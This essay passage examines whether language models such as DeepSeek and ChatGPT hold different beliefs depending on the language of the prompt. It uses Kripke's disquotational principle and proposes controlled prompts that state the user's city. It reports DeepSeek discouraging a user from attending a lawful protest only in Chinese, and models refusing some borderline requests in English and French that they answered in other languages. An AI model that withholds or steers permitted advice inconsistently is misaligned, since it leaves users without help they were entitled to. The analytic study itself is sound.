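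One question came from a user who wants to go to a weekend protest against new labour laws and asks what to say to a sister who thinks it is dangerous. In English, DeepSeek was reassuring and helped the user calm the sister down. In Chinese, it also suggested ways to reassure her, but it consistently tried to talk the user out of going and recommended lawful petitions or contacting representatives instead. When asked in Chinese, ChatGPT still readily gave advice about protesting.

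DeepSeek could have given both answers from a single belief state. Neither version says where the protest is, and "the new labour laws" picks out different laws depending on who is speaking. Kripke excludes sentences of this kind from the disquotational principle, because someone who assents to "You are wonderful" need not think that the reader is wonderful. A question in Chinese more probably comes from China, where a protester may run greater risks. If $c$ is the country and $L$ the language of the question, the danger that the model should expect is

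$$P(\text{danger} \mid L) = \sum_c P(\text{danger} \mid c)\,P(c \mid L).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns a 30 percent chance to serious trouble in China and 2 percent elsewhere. If it also assigns an 80 percent chance that a question in Chinese comes from China, its overall estimate of trouble should be about 24 percent. For a question in English with a 1 percent chance of coming from China, the estimate should be about 2 percent. The advice changes even though the model's estimates for China and elsewhere stay the same.

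Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek's training taught it to discourage protests whenever it writes in Chinese, whoever is asking. Piper regards the reluctance as peculiar to DeepSeek, which fits this explanation somewhat better, since ChatGPT could also guess where its Chinese-speaking users live. A third possibility, and the only one that involves a difference in belief, is that DeepSeek takes protests in general to be more dangerous when it works in Chinese than in English.

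Researchers could add "I live in Toronto" or "I live in Shanghai" to both the English and the Chinese question, and ask each version many more than three times. This would help separate the effect of the language from the effect of where the model assumes the user lives.

| What makes DeepSeek cautious | Chinese question, user in Toronto | English question, user in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| A guess about where the user lives | Little caution | Caution |
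| The language itself | Caution | Little caution |

If the advice follows the city, language was only a cue. If it follows the language, the researchers would still have to distinguish a habit of giving advice from a belief. They could ask in both languages how often police detain people at labour protests in Toronto. If DeepSeek answered in Chinese that this is rare but still advised a user in Toronto to stay at home, its caution would not reflect a belief about the danger. If it answered "common" in Chinese and "rare" in English, a difference in belief would become plausible. Toronto is a better choice than Shanghai for this question because a model trained to be reticent about protests in China may not state its beliefs about them.

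Even when a prompt states the city, its language can suggest other facts about the user. A model may assume that a Chinese speaker in Toronto has relatives in China or is on a student visa, and so advise more caution. The researchers could also state the user's family ties and visa status, or ask the model in a separate conversation to describe the person who wrote the message. If its descriptions differ between the languages, the two prompts still do not describe the same situation.

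Most of Piper's other questions produced similar answers in every language. But when she asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance and respect first in English. DeepSeek consistently put tolerance and respect first in Chinese, so a cultural explanation does not hold up. Piper warns against reading culture into what is often random variation, and the two are hard to tell apart with three attempts per question. She also found that models refused some borderline requests in English and French that they answered in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. By Kripke's stronger principle, a refusal counts as lack of belief only if the speaker is not reticent, and a chatbot that declines to give an opinion is plainly reticent.

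The same design would work for the disputed invention of the radio. Researchers could ask in Italian for a pupil at a school in Moscow, and in Russian for a pupil at a school in Bologna. If the inventor named depends on the school, the model is fitting its answer to the audience, and one belief state that includes the whole dispute could explain this. If the inventor named depends on the language regardless of the school, an inference about the pupil's country can't explain it, and separate belief states remain a possible explanation.
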